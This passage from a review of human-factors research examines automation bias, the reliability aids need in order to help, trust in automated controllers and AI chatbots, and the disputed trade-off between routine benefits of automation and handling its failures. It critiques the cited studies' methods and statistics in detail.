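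Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which professional pilots did no better than the psychology students, who had only an hour's experience and nothing at stake and might simply not have bothered to check. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the pilots received a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate experiment reported by Aviation Today, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with paper checklists. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI system also made radiologists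 less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

In Skitka's report, 48 pairs of students, each with a "co-pilot" who helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems, made as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand cut commission errors to 2.6 out of 6, from 3.8 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions.

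### One problem of attention?

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency and automation bias are largely the same problem. An operator can't attend to everything, so she moves her attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. As long as the automation works, checking less does no harm and leaves her more time for other tasks, which encourages her to check even less. If the automation then misses a fault, she misses it too, and if it gives wrong advice, she follows it because she hasn't collected the evidence that would have contradicted it. In this account, inattention includes looking at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

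This account explains why complacency disappeared in the 1993 study when people had only one task. It also fits the review's finding that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, since experts have limited attention too. According to the review, practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The claim about training and instructions looks too strong, because in Skitka's results a warning about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third.

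Those results also raise doubt about whether omissions and commissions are a single problem. If they have the same cause, a warning that reduces one should presumably reduce the other. Someone who thinks they share a cause could reply that wrong advice is a cue to check, and that people can be trained to respond to it. Nothing prompts a check before an omission, so a person would have to keep checking all the time. Attention would then still be the common cause, but the two errors would need different remedies, and a designer might reasonably treat them as two problems.

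The account is also hard to falsify. An operator who follows wrong advice with the correct reading on the gauge in front of her may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking it in, or may have read it correctly and trusted the aid more. The last is a mistake in weighing evidence and has little to do with attention. An eye tracker can show whether she looked at the gauge, but not whether she took in the reading. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues themselves offered several social explanations. People put in less effort and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they defer to authority. They may treat a computer as a teammate or an authority too.

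Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" lumps together several mechanisms behind errors with computer support, and that it leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which address only some of the causes. Their main example is omission errors with an alerting system in health care. This criticism applies less to the 2010 review, which proposes a mechanism, than to the many people who use "complacency" as if the term itself described a mechanism.

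Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, used a cleaner test. They gave people the same long run of correct advice and varied only the first failure, using missing advice to test complacency and wrong advice to test automation bias. Focusing on the first failure also avoided the usual problem that participants become more careful after they have seen a few failures.

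### How reliable an aid has to be

Skitka's aid was right on 88 percent of events and improved performance overall. A less reliable aid would help less, and at some point people would do better without it. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and removed about 0.52 for each event it got wrong or missed. By a rough estimate from these figures, the gains and losses cancel out at a reliability of about 80 percent. This assumes that every error matters equally and that people would follow a worse aid just as readily. They would probably become more careful, which would lower the break-even point.

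Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled results from many experiments to estimate how reliable alerts and other diagnostic aids must be to help more than they harm. *Separation Management*, a technical note for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, from 16 studies by the note's count. They usually scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), so an aid less than about 70 percent reliable was more likely to do harm than good.

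Scores of this kind throw away information, because a large effect in a small experiment may count as 0 while a trivial effect in a large one counts as 1. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the size of each effect instead, measured in standard deviations. They dropped several studies that had no proper comparison group, including the 1993 complacency experiment, and added three others. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained

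effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which is zero at a reliability of 0.65. The two estimates are close, but the second has a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. Just two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the line would have no crossing point within the data. Only three of the 12 included qualified pilots or air traffic controllers. The figure of 0.70 is therefore better evidence that a break-even point exists than of where it lies for any particular job.

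These analyses define reliability as the share of all cases in which the aid was right, including those in which it was correctly silent. This measure is misleading when faults are rare. The alarm in the earlier base-rate example is right 95 percent of the time, far above the threshold, although 98 percent of its alarms are false. If only one check in a thousand involves a fault, a broken alarm that never sounds would score 99.9 percent.

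Rein and colleagues encountered this problem when they assessed the conflict probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to pass too close. The probe met their threshold if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and fell short if they gave it no credit for these pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to say which pairs were close enough to count.

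### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

Two alarms with the same overall reliability can fail in opposite ways, because making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain the effects of these errors using Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance because the operator learns that an alarm often means nothing, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance because the operator learns that something may be wrong even when the alarm is silent, and starts to check the raw data.

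The effects on the pilot's other work are harder to predict. An alarm that rarely misses anything lets the pilot concentrate on flying until it sounds, but it also interrupts more often. Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off with student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, about half of them on a conflicting course, and an alert classified 75 percent of the aircraft correctly. Among 80 aircraft, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses.

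This result is narrow. Because conflicts were so common in the experiments, the share of alarms that were false rose only from 22 to 28 percent, while the share of silences in which there was a conflict fell from 29 to 18 percent. The pilots therefore had little reason to stop believing the alarm, and good reason to worry less when it was silent.

An experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in the same year suggests the opposite. They compared two aids, each right 60 percent of the time, as students flew a simulated aircraft. One aid caught every fault but also gave false alarms on 80 percent of harmless events, and 44 percent of its alarms were false. Rein and colleagues calculated that this aid worsened performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The other aid never gave a false alarm but missed 80 percent of faults, and it had no statistically significant effect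 on either measure.

Dixon and his colleagues also found that the effects of the two kinds of error overlap more than Meyer's distinction implies. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. One plausible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who responds to one finds nothing wrong and may conclude that the whole device is poor. She learns of a miss only if she happens to be looking at the raw data or if the consequences reach her, so she can trust an alarm that misses faults more than she should.

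Outside the laboratory, the share of false alarms can be higher than in either experiment. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some conflict-detection systems for air traffic control, well over half of the alarms may be false, because real conflicts are rare.

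## Laboratory experiments on trust and the choice of manual control

An operator who distrusts an automatic controller can switch it off and do the job by hand, but she then loses whatever the controller does better. Around 1990, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice using a simulated pasteurisation plant, and much of the later research on trust in automation builds on their results.

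### The pasteurisation plant

In the simulation, raw milk (orange juice in some versions) flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as she can without letting the first vat run dry. She can type in pump rates herself or leave the pump to an automatic controller. In Lee and Moray's version, two pumps and the heater each had an automatic controller that she could switch on or off.

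Experimenters can log every switch between automatic and manual control and ask operators to rate their trust after each run. They can also add faults, such as a pump that delivers 10 percent more than the operator requested or a display that shows the wrong rate.

Muir and Moray reported two experiments with the plant in 1996. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Operators used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less, which could lead to complacency. But monitoring may also affect trust, since an operator who watches a pump closely will see more of its faults.

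Distrust of one function of a pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to independent components. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large constant error. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10 percent too much by asking for less.

### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changes over time. Each participant ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40, one brief and the other continuing. Trust dropped sharply after a fault, though part of the drop came over the next few trials, and trust recovered gradually. When a fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

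Lee and Moray summarised these changes in a time-series equation, a formula that predicts each rating partly from the one before it. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t).

T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's performance (output divided by input), F represents a fault, and a(t) is random variation. The weights A₁ and A₂ give the effects of performance and faults, and A₂ is negative because faults lower trust. The number φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from the previous trial, while φ₂ and φ₃ account for any further effects of that trial's performance and fault.

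Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody tested the assumption that trust is a weighted sum of these terms, and that the equation applies only to experiments with comparable measures of performance and faults. The equation also makes trust rise and fall at the same relative speed, whereas *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several experiments in which failures changed trust much more than successes did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) therefore proposes a model that switches between sets of weights, so that trust can fall quickly and recover slowly.

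### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator's decision to take over depends on more than trust, because she may doubt the pump controller but doubt her own ability even more. Lee (1992) therefore collected ratings of both trust and self-confidence for *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation supervised by Moray. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published this work in 1994.

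Those percentages may overstate the influence of trust. The model also included how much the operator had used the automation just before, and people tend to stay with whichever kind of control they are using, so part of the good fit must come from this habit.

Other experiments support the role of self-confidence. In one that Lee and See describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own behaviour and exactly matched theirs.

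Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, added a threshold to the comparison, so that the modeled operator switches between manual and automatic control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence is large enough. They had noticed that people in a juice-plant experiment usually used automatic control for either all or none of a four-minute trial. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth within trials, and the model accounted for only 6 percent of the variance in one condition. With the threshold, it accounted for 74 to 79 percent across four conditions. However, Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these percentages do not show how well the model would predict the results of a new experiment.

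An example with invented numbers combines Lee and Moray's equation with such a threshold. Suppose that 60 percent of an operator's trust carries over from one trial to the next, and that normal performance adds 3.2 points each time. Her trust will then settle at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 = 8. A fault takes off 2 points in each trial in which it occurs. Her self-confidence stays at 6, and she changes control only when the difference exceeds one point. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out random variation and the two extra delayed effects, and it assumes that the fault does not change the output. If the pump is faulty for two trials and then works again, the result is:

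| Trial | Pump | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Her choice for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 8.0 | +2.0 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | 6.0 | 0.0 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 4.8 | −1.2 | Manual |
| 3 | Normal | 6.1 | +0.1 | Manual |
| 4 | Normal | 6.8 | +0.8 | Manual |
| 5 | Normal | 7.3 | +1.3 | Automatic |

After trial 1, the operator trusts the pump controller no more than herself but keeps using it. After trial 4, she trusts it more than herself but still works by hand. A researcher who recorded only her trust ratings and choices at those two moments would conclude that trust did not affect her choice, although in this example trust determines it completely.

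The last three rows also assume that she can see the repaired controller working while she runs the pump by hand. Gao and Lee point out that whether she can depends on the type of automation. An air traffic controller can watch what a radar is doing even when she does not accept its information, but an operator usually has to switch on an automatic pump controller to find out how well it works. If she never does, she has no reason to regain trust in it and may go on working by hand long after the repair. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment. The juice-plant experiment largely avoided the problem because every trial began in automatic control, so participants regularly saw how the automation was doing, but operators at work may have nothing that prompts them to check.

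### Faith, dependability and predictability

Muir had expected trust in a machine to develop as psychologists thought trust between people did. It would depend first on predictability (whether the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (whether one can count on it in general), and finally on faith that it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen. In the 1996 experiments, the order was reversed. Faith best predicted operators' overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. Researchers have cited this result widely.

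Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment and found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. The first author, Jieun Lee, is not the John Lee of the earlier experiments. Her doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), gives a full account. Twelve male students in Japan learned to run a reprogrammed milk plant and then ran nine versions of it, with different combinations of pump and display errors. The analysis covered nine of the students, because the other three let the vat run dry and crashed the plant. At four points between their first use of the automatic pump and a run of the fault-free plant, dependability accounted for 86 to 92 percent of the variance in overall trust, compared with 26 to 69 percent for faith.

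Nine people are too few to establish a new order, and the wording of the questions may explain much of the result. The question about dependability (how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job) was nearly the same as the question about overall trust (how far she trusted the pump). The faith question was about conditions in which the pump had not yet operated, so it is not surprising that the answers to it were less similar to the overall ratings. Ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated at two of the four points that the analysis could not reliably separate their effects.

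Still, the replication does not support the claim that trust begins with faith. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports two further experiments, which supported neither Muir's original prediction nor the reverse order. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the 2021 attempt as failed, but this applies to the order in which trust develops. The attempt did find the link between trust and use again, though the correlation was only 0.31.

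Jieun Lee calculated this correlation from 324 pairs of observations, 36 from each of the nine students, as if they were independent. Three of the students used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump, so for most of them trust could not have guided a choice from run to run. The correlation may largely reflect a difference between people who like automation and people who don't.

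The students used the automatic pump about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent in the 1996 study. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation, but also that her participants found manual control difficult and expected to score better with the automatic pump. The second explanation would fit John Lee's finding about self-confidence.

### Calibrated trust

In their 2004 review, Lee and See argued that trust depends on what the operator knows about the automation's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it), and does not have to develop in fixed stages. Someone who has read a description of a pump but never used it knows mostly about its purpose, so her early trust may look like faith. This account can explain the 1996 result, but it could also explain a different one, so it is hard to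 disprove unless researchers measure what participants know.

Lee and See were more concerned with whether trust is appropriate than with how to increase it. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities (overtrust) may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) may lead to disuse. Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be inappropriate. Suppose a driver-assistance system handles 98 percent of situations correctly in clear weather and 70 percent in fog, and a driver always trusts it as if the figure were 84 percent. If she drives equally often in both conditions, her trust matches the system's average reliability but is too low in clear weather and too high in fog.

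They therefore added two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right parts of the automation at the right times. If an automated insulin system works better overnight than at meals, a patient shows specific trust by relying on it overnight but checking the doses it proposes at meals. The pasteurisation operators showed some specificity when they stopped trusting one controller but continued to trust the others.

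Trust is only one of several influences on reliance. Lee and See adopted an account from social psychology in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to set it up, or may briefly use one she distrusts to find out how it behaves.

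Responsibility may also affect whether people choose manual control. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in automation with trust in human partners in a simulated process plant. Trust was less closely related to delegation when participants thought they were delegating to a person. Lee and See explain that the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants may have felt that they shared responsibility with a human partner but kept all of it when they used a machine.

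### What changes trust, and by how much

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined results from many experiments. Thirty studies supplied 164 comparisons between groups or conditions, and 16 supplied 63 correlations. The first column of figures gives the average difference in trust in standard deviations (Hedges' g), and the second gives the average correlation:

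| Influence on trust | Difference (g) | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Characteristics of the automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Too few results existed to estimate the effects of environmental factors such as the type of task or the risk involved. This is a serious gap because participants risk little when they make a mistake in a simulated milk plant.

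In the column of correlations, characteristics of the automation accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in trust and those of the person for less than 3 percent. In the column of group differences, the two are nearly equal, possibly because experimenters decide how large a contrast to create, for instance by comparing extreme groups or giving one group unusual instructions, so g partly reflects their choices. The averages also combine very different factors, so a designer could not use them to predict what a particular change would do. They are effects on trust, and the effect on reliance could be smaller.

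### Ratings, behaviour and trustworthiness

To judge whether trust is calibrated, a researcher has to know how much the operator trusts the automation and how trustworthy the automation is. Neither is easy to measure, and studies often measure reliance instead of trust.

Ratings are the most direct measure of an attitude, but they depend on how the question is presented. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) notes that Lee and Moray's instructions introduced trust as one of four criteria for assessing the plant's performance. This may have encouraged participants to base their trust ratings on performance, which would help explain why the equation linked the two. Questionnaires about general attitudes can also mislead. In a 1993 study cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of "complacency" detected 53.4 percent of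 automation failures under constant reliability, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers.

Behaviour is easier to record, but it has causes besides trust, such as a lack of time. Bodily signals have the same weakness. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues see promise in brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements because researchers can record them continuously, but the meaning of these signals depends heavily on the task.

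Trust ratings, rates of reliance and the reliability of the automation would not be directly comparable even if each were measured perfectly. A rating of 8 out of 10 does not mean that the operator expects the automation to be right 80 percent of the time. The rate at which she follows advice also should not match the rate at which the advice is correct. Suppose an aid is right in 90 percent of cases about whether to stop a pump, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and she has no other information. She will be right 90 percent of the time if she always follows the aid, but only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if she follows it in a random 90 percent of cases and does the opposite in the rest. A study that defined calibration as a match between the two rates would nevertheless score the random strategy higher.

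### Trust calibration with AI systems

Researchers now apply these ideas to chatbots and other AI systems. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates its user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the chatbot displays a warning and prompts the language model to give an explanation or a correction. They ran it in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, recording 144 steps.

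The trust estimate weights the user's acceptance of the chatbot's output at about 85 percent and her ratings at about 15 percent. A lawyer who looks up every citation before accepting it could therefore appear to trust the chatbot as much as one who looks up none. The trustworthiness estimate starts from a general benchmark score, and a human observer's judgements then raise or lower it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements do not measure the quality of the answers, and they list the general starting point as one of three departures from their own design requirements. A model with a good overall score may still answer the lawyer's question poorly.

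The other two departures concern the chatbot's responses. Thresholds meant to make it react sooner when the stakes were high did not do so. It was also set to answer overtrust with explanations, although corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the machine's score in all six cases where the researchers observed them. That is a small sample, and the gap can narrow because the score rises while the user's trust stays the same.

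Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, see a problem with trust calibration beyond the difficulty of measuring trust. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, but object to its use for open-ended decisions in medicine, law or personal life, where there may be no correct answer against which to judge the AI. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was justified in trusting the tool's answer, but it would have been more useful to ask whether to wait, turn back or consult someone with more experience.

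The example is a stronger objection to the usual way of measuring calibration than to Lee and See's concept. They defined trust in terms of the person's goals. A tool that finds the shortest path is not trustworthy for a hiker whose goal is to get home safely, even if every distance it gives is correct. Counting only how often people accept correct answers would not reveal this.

Benk and Sokol's argument is stronger when the goal is unsettled. A conversation with an AI system can change what a person wants, and with it the standard for judging whether the system helped. Some researchers hope to solve the measurement problem with decision theory, by comparing people's reliance on advice with the best possible use of it. Benk and Sokol reply that this requires knowing the value of every outcome. Those values are known in a pasteurisation plant, where every litre of milk is either pasteurised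 or not, but someone who asks an AI system whether to change careers may not know what would count as a good result until long after acting on the advice.

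## Tests of whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Automating more of an operator's job usually helps more while the automation works, but many researchers believe it also leaves the operator worse off when the automation fails. They call this the routine–failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. If they are right, automating one more step of a pilot's work will improve nearly every flight but make things worse on the rare flight when the automation fails.

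Most experiments on complacency and automated advice compared people with and without automation, or varied how often it failed. Testing the trade-off between routine performance and handling failures requires at least two degrees of automation. For example, one cockpit aid might mark storms on a map, a second might also recommend a detour, and a third might fly the detour without needing the pilot's approval. On a normal day, the third aid should give the best results for the least work. If the aid misses a storm, however, the trade-off predicts that pilots who have been letting it fly the detours will cope worst, because they have paid the least attention to the weather and the route.

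A designer needs to know the size and direction of both effects. Suppose extra automation saves $1 per hour of normal operation, and failures occur once in 10,000 hours. The automation is then worth having if it adds less than about $10,000 to the cost of each failure. The shape of the relationship matters too. If people handle failures equally well up to a certain degree of automation and worse beyond it, a designer can automate up to that point without a tradeoff.

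### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation. The tasks ranged from process control to flying. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used ranks instead. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people performed. They counted two conditions as tied on performance unless the difference was statistically significant.

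Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. When no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the formula is

τ = (A − D) / √(N × M),

where N is the number of pairs of conditions and M is the number of pairs that differ in performance. A counts the pairs in which more automation goes with better performance, and D the pairs in which it goes with worse. Suppose people perform significantly better with the aid that flies the detour than with either of the others, which tie. Two of the three pairs agree and none disagree, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. An experiment with only two conditions can score only +1, 0 or −1.

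The team then averaged τ across experiments. Return-to-manual performance is how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Experiments in the predicted direction | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | .049 |
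| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | .056 |

All four averages have the sign that the trade-off predicts. τ was also higher for routine than for return-to-manual performance in all but one of the experiments that measured both.

However, only the benefit to routine performance is well established. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible when researchers have a prediction, but two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, putting the other three results above the usual threshold of .05. The workload result is above it even with a one-tailed test. In two experiments, people reported more work with more automation, perhaps because they had to manage the automation as well as the task.

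Like Wickens and Dixon's scores for diagnostic aids, the ranks ignore the size of each effect, so they wouldn't help a designer do the $10,000 calculation. The method may also understate the true effects, because small experiments produce many ties.

The figure for situation awareness is also hard to interpret because, although the team used questionnaires and similar tests where it could, it also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. Those errors are themselves failures to cope with faulty automation, so some of the apparent link between lost awareness and poor handling of failures could come from how the team defined its measures.

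The meta-analysis found no optimal intermediate level of automation. Each increase in degree seemed to add some risk, so the team rejected the simple rule that medium automation is best. Endsley and Kiris had suggested in 1995 that an intermediate level might provide most of the benefit with few of the drawbacks.

### The boundary between analysis and choice

The team suspected that the danger rises sharply when automation goes from only analysing information to choosing actions, because people remember their own choices better than a machine's.

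Six of the 18 experiments had conditions on both sides of this boundary. For these, the team reported an average τ of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. This is weaker support than it looks, because only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. Their τ values were −.816 and −1, which average about −.91, so the reported return-to-manual result rests entirely on these two experiments.

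Two experiments from one group are weak evidence for a general rule, and two members of that group also worked on the meta-analysis. These experiments also strongly influence the overall result, since the average τ for return-to-manual performance in the other seven is only about −.17. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needed independent tests.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

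Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task that day. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, criticized the experiments in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They objected that designers of power stations and aircraft could learn little from such experiments.

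They picked out the four experiments without student participants. Two tested professionals on tasks close to their own jobs, pilots in an airliner simulation and controllers in a traffic simulation. The other two tested military personnel, one of them on a task outside the participants' expertise. The four scores for routine performance were −.816, 0, 0 and +1, an average of about +.05. The average for all sixteen experiments was +.51, and it rises to about +.66 when these four are excluded.

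Four experiments with such different results can't settle whether automation helps professionals, and companies probably wouldn't keep buying autopilots if it didn't. The lack of evidence about failures is more important. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect. So in 2014, researchers had almost no evidence on whether more automation makes failures harder for experienced operators to handle.

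Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire nuclear plant. A computerised system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. The experiment had a manual condition and three higher degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close.

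More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the failure. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

The improvement in awareness is less impressive than it first appears. The slides for Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give statistics for what seems to be the same experiment, carried out in 2002. The test across the four conditions gave F(3, 63) = 2.68 and p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. The slides also give an effect size of 0.30, which would mean that automation explained 30 percent of the relevant variation, but an F of 2.68 with those degrees of freedom implies only 11 percent. The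 larger figure seems to come from a separate test for a steady upward trend, which their 2018 paper mentions in a footnote.

The same slides describe an earlier experiment in a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance during failures. The trade-off again did not appear, but this is also what one would expect if automation makes failures harder to handle only above a certain degree, an explanation that appears in the slides as a question. A model that does not specify this threshold is hard to refute with any single experiment. This experiment was also a weak test because the sample was very small, the participants worked alone rather than in crews, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

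A third study used much more automation. In 2009, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They identified 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

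### What counts as a failure

Several members of the 2014 team replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, welcomed the use of professional crews but made five objections. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

Their most important objection is that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the automation under study, which helped the crew with its procedures and kept working. A good system of this kind might well help a crew handle a stuck valve, and a better one might help more. To test the trade-off, the experimenters should have made the procedure system stop working, recommend a wrong step or leave out something critical.

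This objection seems right about the model, because the return-to-manual results in the meta-analysis all came from breakdowns of the automation itself. But the experiment did test something plant designers want to know, which is whether crews with highly automated procedures will be worse at dealing with faults in the plant. Bainbridge worried about this too, since her operator typically had to take over because the process had gone wrong. The crews showed no sign of the problem, at least while the procedure system was working.

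Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that the usual definition of failure is too narrow because it counts only failures of the support system, according to *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, a commentary on their 2023 paper. A wider definition would make research more relevant to real accidents, but the 2020 experiment would still not be a test of the original prediction.

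Wickens and colleagues also noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as the 2020 paper acknowledged. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether the automation helped the crews in normal conditions, which is one side of the trade-off. Yet the table that Jamieson and Skraaning published in 2018 lists a 0 for the forthcoming nuclear experiment under routine performance and nothing under return-to-manual performance. The 2020 paper instead reports a null result for failure performance. If these are the same data, the researchers changed their minds about which side of the trade-off they had measured.

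The third objection concerns how situation awareness was measured. The crews' score came from a measure called IPAQ, in which operators judge how important various plant parameters are in the current situation. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The reply argued that IPAQ partly reflects general knowledge of the plant, and that a measure based on operators' knowledge of current values would be more suitable. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended IPAQ in their slides because it is sensitive to differences between scenarios and had worked well in a study of teamwork. This is evidence that IPAQ measures something real, but it could still differ from what operators lose when automation takes over.

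With eight crews per condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in how well crews handled failures. If each crew works in both of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only when it is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. So the null result doesn't rule out the possibility that more automation made crews moderately worse at handling failures. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning answered a similar criticism by noting that other experiments in the same laboratory had found the expected effects with much the same methods. Small samples are also a problem for the meta-analysis, which counted every non-significant difference as a tie.

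Finally, the operators' ratings of how difficult it was to stay involved while carrying out the procedures also fitted the trade-off, varying significantly with the degree of automation (F(3, 63) = 5.12). The slides label this result as support for the lumberjack model. The 2020 paper gave it little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought this unfair because the questions dealt directly with the issue under study. Both positions have some merit, since operators may notice a loss of involvement before it is serious enough to affect a short test, but people can also feel uninvolved and still do the job well.

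In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points and kept their sceptical conclusion. They were justified in saying that evidence for the trade-off in complex work was lacking. But this experiment can't support their further claim that the model has little to offer designers, because the automation never failed. They ended the reply by calling the question open, a much weaker position than treating the trade-off as established for automation in general.

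### Two air traffic experiments

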